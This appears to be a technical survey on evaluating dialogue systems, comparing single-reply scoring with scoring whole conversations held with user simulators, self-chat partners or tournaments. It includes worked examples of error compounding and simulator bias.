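# Scoring simulated conversations and scoring single replies in the evaluation of dialogue systems

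## Reply ratings, conversation ratings and simulated partners

A dialogue system is a program that converses with people in ordinary language, either for its own sake or to get something done, such as changing a flight. Its developers want to know how good it is and whether a new version is better than the last. They can rate a single reply, or they can have the system hold a whole conversation and rate that. A whole conversation requires a partner, and people are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use a second program to simulate the person.

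The *system under test* is the chatbot, assistant or agent being evaluated. A *reply-level score* is a rating of one of the system's replies, given the conversation before that reply. A *conversation-level score* is a single rating or outcome for a whole conversation.

Reply ratings and conversation ratings can differ, as an invented example shows. Someone asks a travel assistant for a hotel in Lisbon. The assistant asks about the budget, and the person says 100 euros a night. The assistant asks which part of town, and the person says near the river. The assistant says the riverside is a good choice and asks about the budget again. The person repeats the figure. The assistant asks whether there is a car to park, the person says yes, and the assistant asks about the budget a third time. Each of these five replies looks fine next to the message it answers, since a hotel search does need a budget.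 But the conversation as a whole fails, because the person has given the same figure twice and still has no hotel.

Whether someone who rates single replies would catch this depends on how far back they read. Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, argue that no single turn reveals such faults, in which they include contradicting an earlier promise and asking again for something the customer already gave. That seems too strong for a rater who reads the full history, but it is right about one who reads only the turn being rated. Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2020), in *Spot The Bot*, similarly point out that a chatbot that tends to repeat itself can score well on each reply but badly over a conversation. Conversely, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, note that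 a single score at the end can hide the fact that a system started well and then got much worse.

### Five separate choices

Choosing between what researchers often call "single-turn" and "multi-turn" tests involves at least five decisions, and a tester can make most of them independently.

Where the conversation history comes from matters just as much as whether a reply or a whole conversation is scored. A *fixed context* is a history that someone wrote in advance and that is the same for every system. A *live context* is a history that the system under test helped to produce through its own earlier replies. Fixed contexts make comparison easy because every system answers the same thing, but they can hide a system's tendency to repeat itself, since the history contains none of its own replies. Live contexts can reveal that tendency but make comparison harder. The assistant's last reply shapes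 the user's next message, so two assistants soon have different conversations, which is why *KnowSim* (2026) calls such comparisons challenging. According to *TurnFlow* (2026), most earlier benchmarks avoided the problem by using fixed prompts, finished transcripts or user messages settled beforehand. The last option falls between fixed and live contexts, because the history includes the system's own replies but the user never reacts to them.

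The system's conversation partner can be a person or the system itself, playing both speakers (*self-chat*). It can also be another chatbot, as in the tournament that Deriu and colleagues ran, or a *user simulator*, a program that plays the human user. People are the obvious choice, but the conversations they produce may be unusable. Deriu and colleagues report that the organisers of one chatbot competition discarded half of the conversations between people and bots because the quality was too low. Simulated users are cheaper than people. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) paid about six cents per task for the simulated users in *τ²-Bench*.

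The *judge* does the scoring and need not be the partner. A participant knows what the conversation felt like, but has to chat and assess at the same time. An outside reader can concentrate on assessing, though Smith and colleagues suspect that it is harder to rate a conversation one took no part in. A language model can also judge, as in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), which tests effects on users' wellbeing. Where the task has a checkable result, a short program can judge. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents by checking the shop's database after the conversation ends.

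Finally, the judge can either rate each system alone, say from 1 to 5, or make a *pairwise comparison* and pick the better of two replies or two conversations. People compare two things more reliably than they rate one thing on an absolute scale, and their standards drift over time. Pairwise comparison avoids some of these problems, but it takes a lot of work when there are many systems.

The table below shows how common methods combine these choices. ACUTE-EVAL, in the fourth row, is a 2019 method in which readers compare two finished conversations side by side.

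| Method | What is scored | History | Partner | Judge | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn test | one reply | fixed | none | outside reader or language model | either |
| Rating every reply during a chat | each reply | live | person | the participant | either |
| Rating at the end of a chat | conversation | live | person | the participant | absolute |
| ACUTE-EVAL | conversation | live | person, or the system itself | outside reader | pairwise |
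| Tournament of Deriu and colleagues | opening stretch of a conversation | live | another chatbot | outside reader | pairwise |
| Service tasks of Yao and colleagues | outcome of a conversation | live | user simulator | programmed check | absolute |
| Wellbeing test of Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | conversation | live | user simulator | language model | absolute |

The second row causes the most confusion. It scores single replies rather than the whole conversation, but it is not a single-turn test, because the replies come from a real conversation that the system has helped shape. In the version that Smith and colleagues used, a paid worker and a bot exchange six messages each. The worker marks each reply as engaging, human-like or interesting where that applies, then rates the conversation from 1 to 5 at the end, so the same conversation yields scores for both the replies and the whole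 conversation. In their pairwise version, two systems each offer a reply to every message from the worker, who picks one, and the conversation continues from that reply. The history is still from a live conversation, but it can include replies from both systems.

### How a user simulator runs

The simplest artificial user is a recording of the customer's half of an old conversation, which a tester plays back message by message to the new system. Luo and Gao, who work on business assistants at Meta, explain that this fails because real customers write things like "yes" and "that one", which stop making sense when the new system asks a different question or lists its options in a different order. An artificial user therefore has to be able to react to the system's replies.

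Most simulators today are language models instructed to play a part. *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the simulator as drawing its next message *u*ₜ from the distribution *P*(*u*ₜ | *C*ₜ₋₁, Ψ), where *C*ₜ₋₁ is everything both sides have said before turn *t* and Ψ is what the tester has specified about the person. Ψ may be a short *persona* (a description of a character) or the full chat history of a real person. It may also be empty, in which case the simulator plays nobody in particular.

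In one task from Yao and colleagues, the simulator receives private instructions before the conversation starts. It is told to play Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only one of these is possible, Davis prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to know both amounts. Davis is also in debt, sad and very brief. The assistant does not see these instructions. It has the shop's policy document and tools for reading and changing the shop's database. The simulator cannot see what the assistant does with them, so each side has to get what it needs from the other through the conversation.

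The simulator opens with a request. The assistant answers, perhaps after looking up an order. The testing program adds the answer to the history, and the simulator's language model generates the next customer message from its instructions and the conversation so far. This repeats until the simulator produces a stop message. A script then scores the conversation, regardless of how it was phrased. It checks whether the final database matches the one correct end state, in which the water bottle is being returned and nothing else has changed. It also checks whether the assistant's messages contained both amounts, 54.04 and 41.64. Each check gives 0 or 1, and the score is their product, so the assistant has to pass both.

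This only works if the instructions allow exactly one correct ending. For example, if they do not say how Davis wants to pay, the simulator may answer differently each time, and the correct database will change with the answer. Yao and colleagues ran each task, read the results and rewrote the instructions until they found no more ambiguity. Even then, a pass does not prove good service, because an assistant that processed the return without first asking for confirmation would break the shop's rules and still get full marks.

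Barres and colleagues later made the simulator's instructions more explicit by listing what the customer knows and does not know. One traveller, for example, wants the same flight as last time but does not know the flight number. The simulator has to reveal information gradually, when the assistant asks, and to treat anything missing from its instructions as unknown. It has separate stop signals for a finished task, a transfer to another agent, and a conversation that goes beyond what the instructions cover. In the telephone-support tasks, the simulated customer also has a simulated phone. The phone might be in airplane mode with a badly seated SIM card, and the assistant, which cannot touch it, has to talk the customer through the repair. The test ends with a check of whether the phone has service.

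Many things worth testing can't be checked in a database. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tested, among other things, whether assistants encourage people to think for themselves. In one example, a learner torn between a design course and a programming course asks the assistant to choose. The simulator has the learner's persona and goal, plus a hidden goal of getting the assistant to fail. It also has objectives for particular turns, such as mentioning an approaching enrolment deadline at turn three, in words that suit the conversation so far. Before each message, the simulator writes a short plan that the assistant never receives. The conversation ends when the simulator signals that it should, or after six turns.

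A second language model then receives the finished conversation and a description of the behaviour, but not the simulator's instructions, and decides whether the behaviour occurred, for example whether the assistant invited the learner to weigh the options. Unlike a rater of single replies, this judge needs a rule for assistants that do the right thing at turn two and the opposite at turn five. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues attach such rules to their criteria where the evidence might conflict.

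In all these designs, the simulator is part of the measuring instrument. Luo and Gao warn that a fluent simulator that silently changes the task can make an unchanged assistant look better or worse than before. Their own simulator must express every request from the original conversation without adding new ones, and this takes priority over sounding natural.

### From spoken dialogue systems to language models

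Simulated users go back at least to 1997, when Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed one for evaluating spoken dialogue systems, such as those that took travel bookings. *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, by Schatzmann, Georgila and Young, recounts that it produced actions such as "give the destination" rather than words, and chose each one by its probability given only the system's last action. Its answers often fitted the question but made no sense in the wider dialogue, so later designs gave the simulated user a goal to stick to. By the mid-2000s simulated users were mainly used for training because, as Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (2006), there were far too few recorded dialogues for a system to learn a good strategy from, and a simulated user could supply any number.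 Rule-based simulators followed, with a goal and an agenda of things still to say. Around 2019, researchers working on open-ended chatbots, which have no booking to complete, turned to self-chat to produce conversations for rating without human partners. Meanwhile, simulators for task-oriented systems became language models that needed fine-tuning on annotated dialogues from one domain, which limited their use on new systems, as *Large Language Models as User-Agents for Evaluating Task-Oriented-Dialogue Systems* (2024) points out. General-purpose models then made most of that training unnecessary. By the time of *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), most existing work simply prompted an assistant model to play the user.

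### What is at issue

Does scoring whole simulated conversations reveal differences between systems that scoring single replies misses? The answer depends on each method's *sensitivity*, meaning how readily it detects a real difference between two systems.

Simulated partners can be judged as replacements for people by two standards, and a simulator can meet one without the other. *Rank agreement* is how far two methods put the same systems in the same order. *Calibration* is how closely success rates with simulated users match those with people. A simulator so helpful that it raised every system's success rate by twenty points would have perfect rank agreement but poor calibration. It might be good enough for choosing between two assistants but quite misleading for deciding whether either is ready for customers.

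As the table shows, a single-turn test with human readers differs from a simulated conversation judged by a language model in what is scored, the history, the partner, the judge and often the scale. If the two tests give different results for a system, the level of scoring is only one possible reason.

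## Why good replies need not add up to a good conversation

The hotel assistant that keeps asking about the budget gives five replies that are each acceptable, but the conversation as a whole is bad. Some notation helps explain what causes such a gap, how large it can get, and when it changes which of two systems ranks higher.

Let *s* be the system under test, *h* a conversation history and *a* the reply that *s* gives to it. A judge rates the reply's quality *q*(*h*, *a*) between 0 and 1. In a single-turn test the histories are fixed contexts from a collection *D*. The reply-level score is the average quality over that collection:

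*R*(*s*) = E[*q*(*h*, *a*)], with *h* from *D* and *a* from *s*

E stands for the expected value, the average over many draws.

For the conversation-level score, let *p* be the partner, whether a person or a simulator, and *c* a whole conversation. The partner writes a message *m*₁, the system replies with *a*₁, the partner reacts with *m*₂, and so on. The probability of any particular conversation is

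P(*c*) = *p*(*m*₁) · *s*(*a*₁ | *m*₁) · *p*(*m*₂ | *m*₁, *a*₁) · *s*(*a*₂ | *m*₁, *a*₁, *m*₂) · …

where the vertical bar means "given". A judge gives the whole conversation a value *v*(*c*), also between 0 and 1, and the score is

*V*(*s*, *p*) = E[*v*(*c*)], with *c* from *s* and *p* together

The system enters *R* once, through the reply. It enters *V* at every turn, and again through whatever its replies make the partner write.

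### Where the difference comes from

Suppose a tester has a reply-level score *R*(*s*) and a score from simulated conversations, *V*(*s*, sim). Two scores in between make it possible to change one thing at a time. Let *L*(*s*) be the average quality of the replies that *s* gives in live conversations with people, under the same judge and instructions as in *R*. Let *L\**(*s*) be the average quality of those same replies when the judge has everything the conversation judge has. Then

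*V*(*s*, sim) − *R*(*s*) = [*L*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)] + [*L\**(*s*) − *L*(*s*)] + [*V*(*s*, people) − *L\**(*s*)] + [*V*(*s*, sim) − *V*(*s*, people)]

The in-between scores cancel, so the equation always holds. From left to right, the brackets contain the effects of the histories, the judge's material, how turns combine into a whole, and the partner. Changing these factors in another order would alter the size of each effect but not the total.

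Conversation histories matter because a system with a bad habit creates the situations in which the habit shows. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compare the histories a system produces with recorded ones in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, a paper on training dialogue systems. They prove that the mismatch grows from one turn to the next by no more than the difference between how the system and the recorded assistant would reply. The mismatch is zero at the opening message and can build up from there. In their example, a maths tutor makes a mistake in its first reply. A real student objects or gets confused, but recordings of flawless lessons contain no such moment, so they can't show how the tutor would handle it.

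The same reply can get a lower rating because of what else the judge sees, as with the third question about the budget. But a judge of whole conversations doesn't always see more than a judge of single replies. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for user simulators, gives the rater either the full conversation or only its outcome, such as a finished document. A rater with only the document cannot tell whether the user had to ask for every change twice. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) ran language models through long chains of dependent requests to web services, with no simulated user. On chains of twenty subtasks, excluding those that no model passed, 219 runs failed. In 169 of them, the model left the database in the correct state but gave a wrong or incomplete final answer, so a judge that checked only the database would have passed them.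 Nearly all of these 169 runs came from two of the test's simulated settings, so the share could be very different elsewhere.

People give some turns more weight than others when they judge a conversation. Smith and colleagues point to psychological research in which the beginning and end of a sequence count for more than the middle, with extra weight on the end when people judge straight away. *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022) found part of this pattern in dialogues, where a successful suggestion in the final turn affected the overall impression more than the earlier turns did. Some qualities, such as diversity, also exist only at the level of the conversation. *DynaEval* (2021) describes a 2020 study by Mehri and Eskenazi in which the chatbots of the time scored higher than humans on how interesting, engaging and specific their turns were, but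 far lower on the coherence, likability and diversity of whole dialogues.

The partner, finally, affects what the system does as well as how its replies go down. In *PRISM-X* (2026), language models behaved differently with simulated users than with people, partly because the simulated users wrote differently. Wang and colleagues put a limit on the damage. For any given system, the total reward with simulated users differs from the total with real ones by at most

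*M* · Σ (*H* − *i*) *δᵢ*, summed over turns *i* = 0 to *H* − 1

Here *H* is the number of turns, *M* the largest reward a turn can earn, and *δᵢ* the average difference between the real and simulated users' probabilities for the next message at turn *i*. Early differences raise the limit most because they affect every later turn. If *δᵢ* is the same at every turn, doubling the length of the conversation roughly quadruples the limit. The actual error can be smaller than the limit, because a simulator can be quite unrealistic in ways that don't affect the score.

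A tester who only wants to know which of two systems is better can subtract one system's equation from the other's. Parts that are equal for both cancel out, so only parts that differ can affect the comparison. For example, if live histories lower each system's score by five points, the comparison stays the same.

### Small faults over ten turns

The simplest argument for testing whole conversations is that the chance of at least one faulty reply grows with the number of turns. Suppose a conversation succeeds only if every reply is sound, and each reply is sound with probability *r*, independently of the others. A conversation of *n* turns then succeeds with probability *r*ⁿ.

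Suppose 98% of system A's replies are sound and 95% of system B's are, and that errors are independent. The chance that every reply in a ten-turn conversation is sound is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, for A and 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, for B. A 3-point gap in single replies becomes a gap of about 22 points in whole conversations. The gap widens to about 33 points at thirty turns, then narrows to about 13 by a hundred, because most conversations with either system then contain at least one unsound reply.

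Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find how many turns it takes for the chance of a faultless run to fall to one half. The result is ln 0.5 / ln *r* turns, which is about 34 for A and between 13 and 14 for B. When *r* is close to 1, a small improvement in single replies therefore makes the expected faultless run much longer.

This is a weaker argument for conversation-level testing than it seems. A ten-turn conversation yields ten reply scores but only one conversation score, and with these numbers the two methods need nearly the same number of replies to detect the difference. Running whole conversations adds information only when faults are not independent, because otherwise the reply score already determines the result.

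### When faults are not independent

Faults may cluster in a few conversations. Suppose all of B's faults fall in the same 5% of conversations, perhaps those about a city for which it has no data. B then completes 95% of its conversations without a fault, while A still completes 82%, even though B's replies are worse on average. Averaging reply scores cannot show this, because the average is the same however the faults are spread.

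Wan and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 did much better on chains of web requests than independence would predict. The model passed 94.9% of the subtasks when it did them separately, which would imply a pass rate of about 35% on chains of twenty, but it passed 72.7% of them. One likely reason is that successes cluster, since a model that copes with the early subtasks in a given setting tends to cope with the later ones. The other is that the grading was more lenient than the formula assumes, because a chain could pass without every intermediate step being right.

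A system may also repair its errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without repairs, about 10% of runs survive a hundred steps. If the system has a 25% chance per step of correcting an existing error, about 60% survive. Both systems make new errors at the same rate, so a single-turn test on error-free histories would give them the same score. Testers can add errors to the histories, but they have to guess which ones the system would make.

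In the worst case, one fault leads to more. The standard result comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded decisions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked with video games, including a racing game. A program that has copied a good driver may do well wherever that driver went, but once it drifts to the edge of the track, where the driver never was, it has no example to copy and may drift further.

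Suppose the program errs with probability *ε* in the situations that the expert gets into, and each step can cost at most 1. One might expect an extra cost of about *Tε* over *T* steps. Ross and Bagnell showed that it can reach the order of *T*²*ε*. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result as

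*J*(program) ≤ *J*(expert) + *T*²*ε*

where *J* is the total expected cost, and note that in some problems the cost really does grow with the square of the length. For dialogue, the expert's situations correspond to fixed histories taken from good conversations, *ε* to the rate of faulty replies on those histories, and *J* to what happens in a live conversation.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows quickly where the square comes from. The first error comes at turn *t* with probability *ε*(1 − *ε*)ᵗ⁻¹. If the program never recovers, it wastes that turn and all later ones, *T* − *t* + 1 in total. Summing over *t* gives an expected waste of about 1.0 turns out of ten for A, with *ε* = 0.02, and about 2.4 for B, with *ε* = 0.05. If each error affected only its own turn, the figures would be 0.2 and 0.5. Over twenty turns A wastes about 3.7, so doubling the length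 more than triples the loss.

In most conversations, mistakes are easier to recover from than this. Ross and colleagues also prove that the extra cost is at most *uTε* if no single mistake adds more than *u* to the cost of what follows, and if *ε* is the error rate in situations that the program itself gets into. If *u* is small and constant, the extra cost grows linearly with *T*. A customer who answers "no, the 14th" can correct a booking in one turn, which keeps *u* small. Because *ε* must be measured in situations the program itself gets into, a fault rate from fixed histories does not qualify, which is a reason to rate replies inside live conversations.

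Later work has weakened the result further, though more for training than for testing. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that growth need not be quadratic when the program learns with a logarithmic loss, which penalises it more the less probability it gave to the expert's choice. Under some conditions the growth is then linear, or the length makes no difference. But a single-turn test that counts faulty replies doesn't measure that loss, and the paper confirms that the quadratic limit cannot be improved in general for a plain count of wrong choices in the expert's situations. How often language models get near the bad case has to be measured. Sinha and colleagues found that models' own earlier errors led to more errors in those that answer directly, but not in recent ones that reason first.

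### Faults that a long conversation hides

Averaging has the opposite effect to compounding and can make a serious error look minor. Suppose two health assistants each advise a worried parent over ten turns, and their replies are equally good except that the second assistant gives a dangerous dose in its fourth. If that reply scores 0 and every other reply scores 1, a single-turn test with the same conversation history gives the assistants 1 and 0. Averaged over the conversation, their scores are 1 and 0.9, and over forty turns with the same single error they would be 1 and 0.975. A judge who gives one overall rating may overlook the dose, particularly if the conversation ends well. In *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, 43% of the irrelevant turns occurred in dialogues that counted as satisfactory.

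One remedy is to give the conversation the score of its worst reply. *Soda-Eval* (2024) argues that this represents a dialogue better than the average does, since a dialogue with a critical error can hardly be good. But in the paper's own test of this method, most dialogues scored 2, which makes it hard to tell systems apart.

So the direction of the effect depends on *v*, the rule that turns a conversation into a score. The 3-point gap between A and B grows to 22 points over ten turns if a conversation passes only when every reply is sound, but stays at 3 points at any length if the score is the share of sound replies.

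A live conversation can also miss a fault because it never reaches the point where the fault would appear. A fixed history can place every assistant at the moment when the parent asks about the dose. If only one simulated conversation in fifty reaches that question, an assistant that always answers it wrongly loses at most 2 points out of 100.

### When a biased simulator changes the ranking

Write *b*(*s*) for the simulator's bias with system *s*, that is, *V*(*s*, sim) − *V*(*s*, people). The difference that a tester observes between A and B is then

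*V*(A, sim) − *V*(B, sim) = [*V*(A, people) − *V*(B, people)] + [*b*(A) − *b*(B)]

Two booking assistants, A and B, might succeed with 70% and 60% of real customers. If a simulator adds 15 points to both rates, their order and the gap between them stay the same. The order can stay the same even if the simulator raises one rate more than the other. For example, a simulator that halves every system's failures gives rates of 85% and 80%, so A still leads, but the gap is half as large and harder to detect.

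Now suppose that success means the customer accepts the booking, and that the simulator accepts any booking at all. Out of 100 real customers, A fails 30. It finds no flight for 25 of them and offers 5 a wrong flight, which they reject. B fails 40, finding no flight for 20 and offering 20 a wrong one. The simulator accepts all the wrong flights, which raises A's score from 70% to 75% and B's from 60% to 80%, so the worse assistant scores higher. The simulator follows the same rule with both, but its bias differs because the assistants fail in different ways, and a simulator may miss one kind of failure and not the other. In general, the ranking reverses whenever the worse system's bias exceeds the better one's by more than the true gap between them.

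Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, deliberately introduced a system-dependent bias. They told simulated users to excuse one agent's errors, accept its imperfect work and give it warmer feedback, and the agents' scores and ranks changed. This shows that such a bias can alter a ranking in practice, but not how often it arises without such instructions. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated and human users but tested only one agent, GPT-4o, so it could not show whether the simulator's error varies between agents.

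Opinion surveys make it easier to measure how much bias cancels in a comparison. Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, had six language models answer 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries and compared the results with real responses. The six models shared 58% of the variance in their errors. About two thirds of that shared part was the same in every country, so subtracting one country's results from another's removed it. Even so, the average error fell only from about 20 percentage points for a single country to about 17 for a difference between two. If systems under test behave like countries in this respect, comparing them removes some of the simulator's bias but leaves most of the error. Running several simulators and looking for disagreement would not expose all the remaining error, because 21% of the original error variance came from errors that differed between countries but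 were common to all six models.

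## Chatbots talking to themselves or to each other

The cheapest conversation partner for a chatbot is another copy of itself, since even a thousand of these self-chats require only computing time. The chatbots that researchers first ranked this way, around 2019, are long obsolete, but how much their rankings changed with the partner still matters, because in self-chat each system's partner is exactly as good as it is.

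### Two conversations side by side

Li, Weston and Roller (2019), in *ACUTE-EVAL*, objected to both of the usual ways of having people judge chatbots. Single-turn pairwise tests are cheap and unaffected by how strict a reader is, but their fixed contexts, usually taken from conversations between people, hide a system's tendency to repeat itself. Rating a whole chat on a scale covers repetition, but some raters are harsher or more erratic than others, so real differences often fail to reach statistical significance. Raters also judge later systems by the first ones they saw. Scores from separate studies are therefore hard to compare, and anyone with a new chatbot has to pay to have the old ones rated again.

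Li and colleagues proposed a procedure in which the tester first collects conversations for systems A and B, either with people or in self-chat. A reader then sees one whole conversation from each system, side by side, with the tested speaker's messages in colour and the other speaker's in grey. The reader answers one question, such as "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?", by picking one of the two coloured speakers, and gives a short reason. After many choices, a binomial test shows whether A's share of the wins differs from one half by more than chance would explain.

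The wording of the question affects how often readers agree. Li and colleagues tried thirteen versions, each on about 20 readers, using pairs of conversations in which a person was clearly better than a weak chatbot. With the best wording of a question about which speaker was more interesting, 86.7% of readers gave the same answer, compared with 69.6% when the question was which speaker was more boring. Li and colleagues also dropped readers who failed a control comparison or never gave a reason.

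They then ranked seven chatbots twice, once from conversations with people and once from self-chats. The two rankings were the same except for one system, a competition entry from the company Hugging Face. It came fourth with human partners and last in self-chat, where its conversations quickly degenerated. It won 55% of comparisons against KVMemNN, a simple baseline that picks its replies from a stored collection, when both talked with people, but only 26% in self-chat. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.79 for the two rankings and would be 1 without the Hugging Face model.

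Li and colleagues attributed the collapse to a flaw in the model and still recommended self-chat for early development, with some caution. The flaw evidently mattered much less when a person wrote every other message.

Self-chat also made differences easier to detect. Earlier studies had published scale ratings for nine pairs in the test of how engaging the speakers were, and those ratings separated five of the pairs significantly. Side-by-side reading separated only three when the chatbots had talked to people, but all nine when they had talked to themselves, so the extra sensitivity in this test came from self-chat rather than the side-by-side comparison. On conversations about Wikipedia topics, side-by-side reading separated eight pairs even with human partners, while ratings separated six. Detecting more differences helps only if they also exist when people use the systems, and self-chat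 reversed the Hugging Face model's result against KVMemNN.

### Replacing the readers with a formula

Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems*, also removed the readers. "Self-play" is another name for self-chat. They built twelve chatbots from three designs. Half learned from film dialogue and half from Reddit conversations, and half of each group had an addition meant to help them keep track of emotion and meaning. People chatted with the bots for at least three turns and then rated them, producing 565 ratings.

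A program measured features of these conversations, including emotional tone, how close each reply was in meaning to the message before it, the number of words and questions, and how often the user typed "ha". A linear regression then found the weights that best predicted people's quality ratings. To score a chatbot, Ghandeharioun and colleagues fitted the weights on conversations with the other eleven, had the chatbot talk to itself 100 times for ten turns each, and applied the weights to the features of those conversations.

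The scores correlated with the quality ratings from live chats at more than 0.7, while earlier automatic metrics stayed below 0.5. Leaving out the tested chatbot was sensible, since otherwise the formula could have been fitted to the ratings it was supposed to predict. But with only twelve chatbots, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.7 runs from about 0.2 to 0.9.

A more awkward problem is that people preferred almost all the Reddit chatbots to the film ones. The correlation between a chatbot's training data and its quality rating is 0.83, calculated from the average ratings in the paper. A formula could therefore reach 0.7 by telling the two groups apart, even if it couldn't rank the chatbots within either group.

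Ghandeharioun and colleagues advised against using the self-chat score in this form as a training target, because one model produces the entire conversation. They suggested having the chatbot talk to an outside baseline or a fixed copy of itself instead.

### Tournaments between different chatbots

Deriu and colleagues paired each chatbot with every other one. For each pair they generated 45 conversations, each starting from the first exchange of a conversation between people. They cut the conversations off at several points, for example after two, three and five exchanges, and mixed them with conversations between people. Different readers saw each length and labelled each speaker as human, bot or unsure. A speaker labelled human beats one labelled unsure, who beats one labelled bot.

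These wins rank the chatbots against each other but don't show how convincing any of them is, so Deriu and colleagues also estimated how many exchanges each chatbot lasted before readers recognised it as a machine. If a reader calls a speaker a bot after five exchanges, the speaker was recognisable at some point within those five, and if not, it lasted at least five. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, turns these incomplete observations into a curve for each chatbot. The curves gave the same rankings as the wins, apart from one swap between two chatbots that neither method could separate reliably.

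Readers took about 24 seconds to judge one stretch of chat in the style of PersonaChat, a collection of small talk between strangers, while a person took almost four minutes to hold such a conversation with a chatbot. A stable ranking needed between 33 and just over 40 conversations per pair of chatbots, depending on the material. Every chatbot has to talk to every other, so the time needed grows with the square of their number, but Deriu and colleagues calculated that the tournament would still take less time than having people chat with the systems for pools of up to 51.

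In this tournament, KVMemNN won 77% of the decisions between it and the Hugging Face model, but the competition in which people had chatted with both ranked the Hugging Face model higher. The change of partner may not fully explain this reversal, because Deriu and colleagues asked who seemed human, while the competition asked how much people had enjoyed the chat. But Li and colleagues found the same reversal when they kept the question fixed and changed only the partner.

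Later tournaments used language models. In *Auto-Arena* (2024), two models answer a question and then criticise each other's answers over several rounds before a committee judges them. Debating an opponent is demanding, but it is not much like talking with a user.

### When every system has a different partner

A tester who wants to know how A and B compare with the same partner *p* needs the difference between their conversation-level scores, *V*(A, *p*) − *V*(B, *p*). Self-chat gives

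*V*(A, A) − *V*(B, B) = [*V*(A, *p*) − *V*(B, *p*)] + [*V*(A, A) − *V*(A, *p*)] − [*V*(B, B) − *V*(B, *p*)]

The last two brackets show how much each system gains or loses by talking to itself instead of to *p*. This effect, like a simulator's bias, cancels only if it is the same for both systems, but the Hugging Face model lost far more than the others.

Self-chat can make a chatbot look worse or better than it does with a person. A weak chatbot may look worse because its copy has to respond to its dull questions and muddled answers. But it may look better if its questions don't expose its faults. For example, if a chatbot can't handle follow-up questions and never asks any, the fault won't show until it talks to a person who does.

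A tournament makes partners more varied, but each system still has a slightly different set of them. In a pool of three, for example, A talks to B and C while B talks to A and C. *Bipartite-play Dialogue Collection for Practical Automatic Evaluation of Dialogue Systems* (Sato, Kishinami and colleagues, 2022) proposes giving every system the same fixed set of partners, none of which is under test. It compares this "bipartite" design with self-chat and with a full tournament ("all-play-all") on eleven chatbots, using 24 others as the fixed partners.

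An automatic score measured how unlikely a large chatbot was to give a negative answer to each of the system's messages, averaged over the messages. All three designs apply this score to single replies in a live context, so they differ only in the conversation partner. For comparison, crowdworkers rated 50 conversations between people and each chatbot. The table shows the rank correlations between the automatic scores and these ratings.

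| Partner | Specific | Sensible | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system itself | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| The other systems under test | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Fixed set of outside chatbots | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

Self-chat came last on all three qualities, but not by much. With eleven systems, a difference of 0.08 is roughly the effect of moving one system four places in an otherwise perfect order. Self-chat also needed 1,000 conversations per system before its ranking settled, though the other designs used more in total because they had many more pairs.

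The fixed partners performed as well as the tournament, but no better. Their advantage is that nobody can change the result by choosing the competitors. Sato and colleagues tried to change tournament results this way, using pools made up of one chatbot they wanted to favour, one they wanted to harm, and two closely related to the second. Similar chatbots tend to repeat themselves when they talk to each other, and the automatic score penalises repetition. When the chatbot they wanted to harm was a version of DialoGPT, four of the ten they tried to favour had ranked below it in the original pool, and two of those four overtook it when only the pool changed. When it was a version of Blender, two of nine did.

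An example from Sato and colleagues shows how a poor partner can cause poor replies. A small chatbot playing a sales manager talked sensibly about work and chess with a good partner. With a weaker partner that kept asking where the company was, it said first the Midwest and then Los Angeles. A tester might reasonably want to know about both conversations, since real users also ask clumsy questions. In self-chat, however, the system under test affects how often such questions come up.

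Fixed partners may still not react as people do. Sanders, Schwartz and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Proper Evaluation of Automated Conversational Systems*, tested an earlier self-chat result with people. The chatbot asked for donations to a charity. One version planned ahead by simulating how the conversation might continue after each candidate reply, and in self-chat it had produced warmer conversations and more willingness to donate. Thirty students each chatted with one of the two versions. Those who used the planning version rated it friendlier and, with borderline significance, more confident, which fits the self-chat result. But they were less willing to use it again, and answers to the two questions about donating did not differ significantly between the versions.

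Sanders and colleagues suspected that the planning version pushed too hard, but the students' answers about feeling pressured did not differ significantly either. A simpler explanation may be the delay. Planning added five to ten seconds to each reply, which the students noticed but which would not affect a chatbot talking to itself. The evidence is also thin. Each group had only 14 people after exclusions, and with 19 questions, about one would pass the 5% threshold by chance alone.

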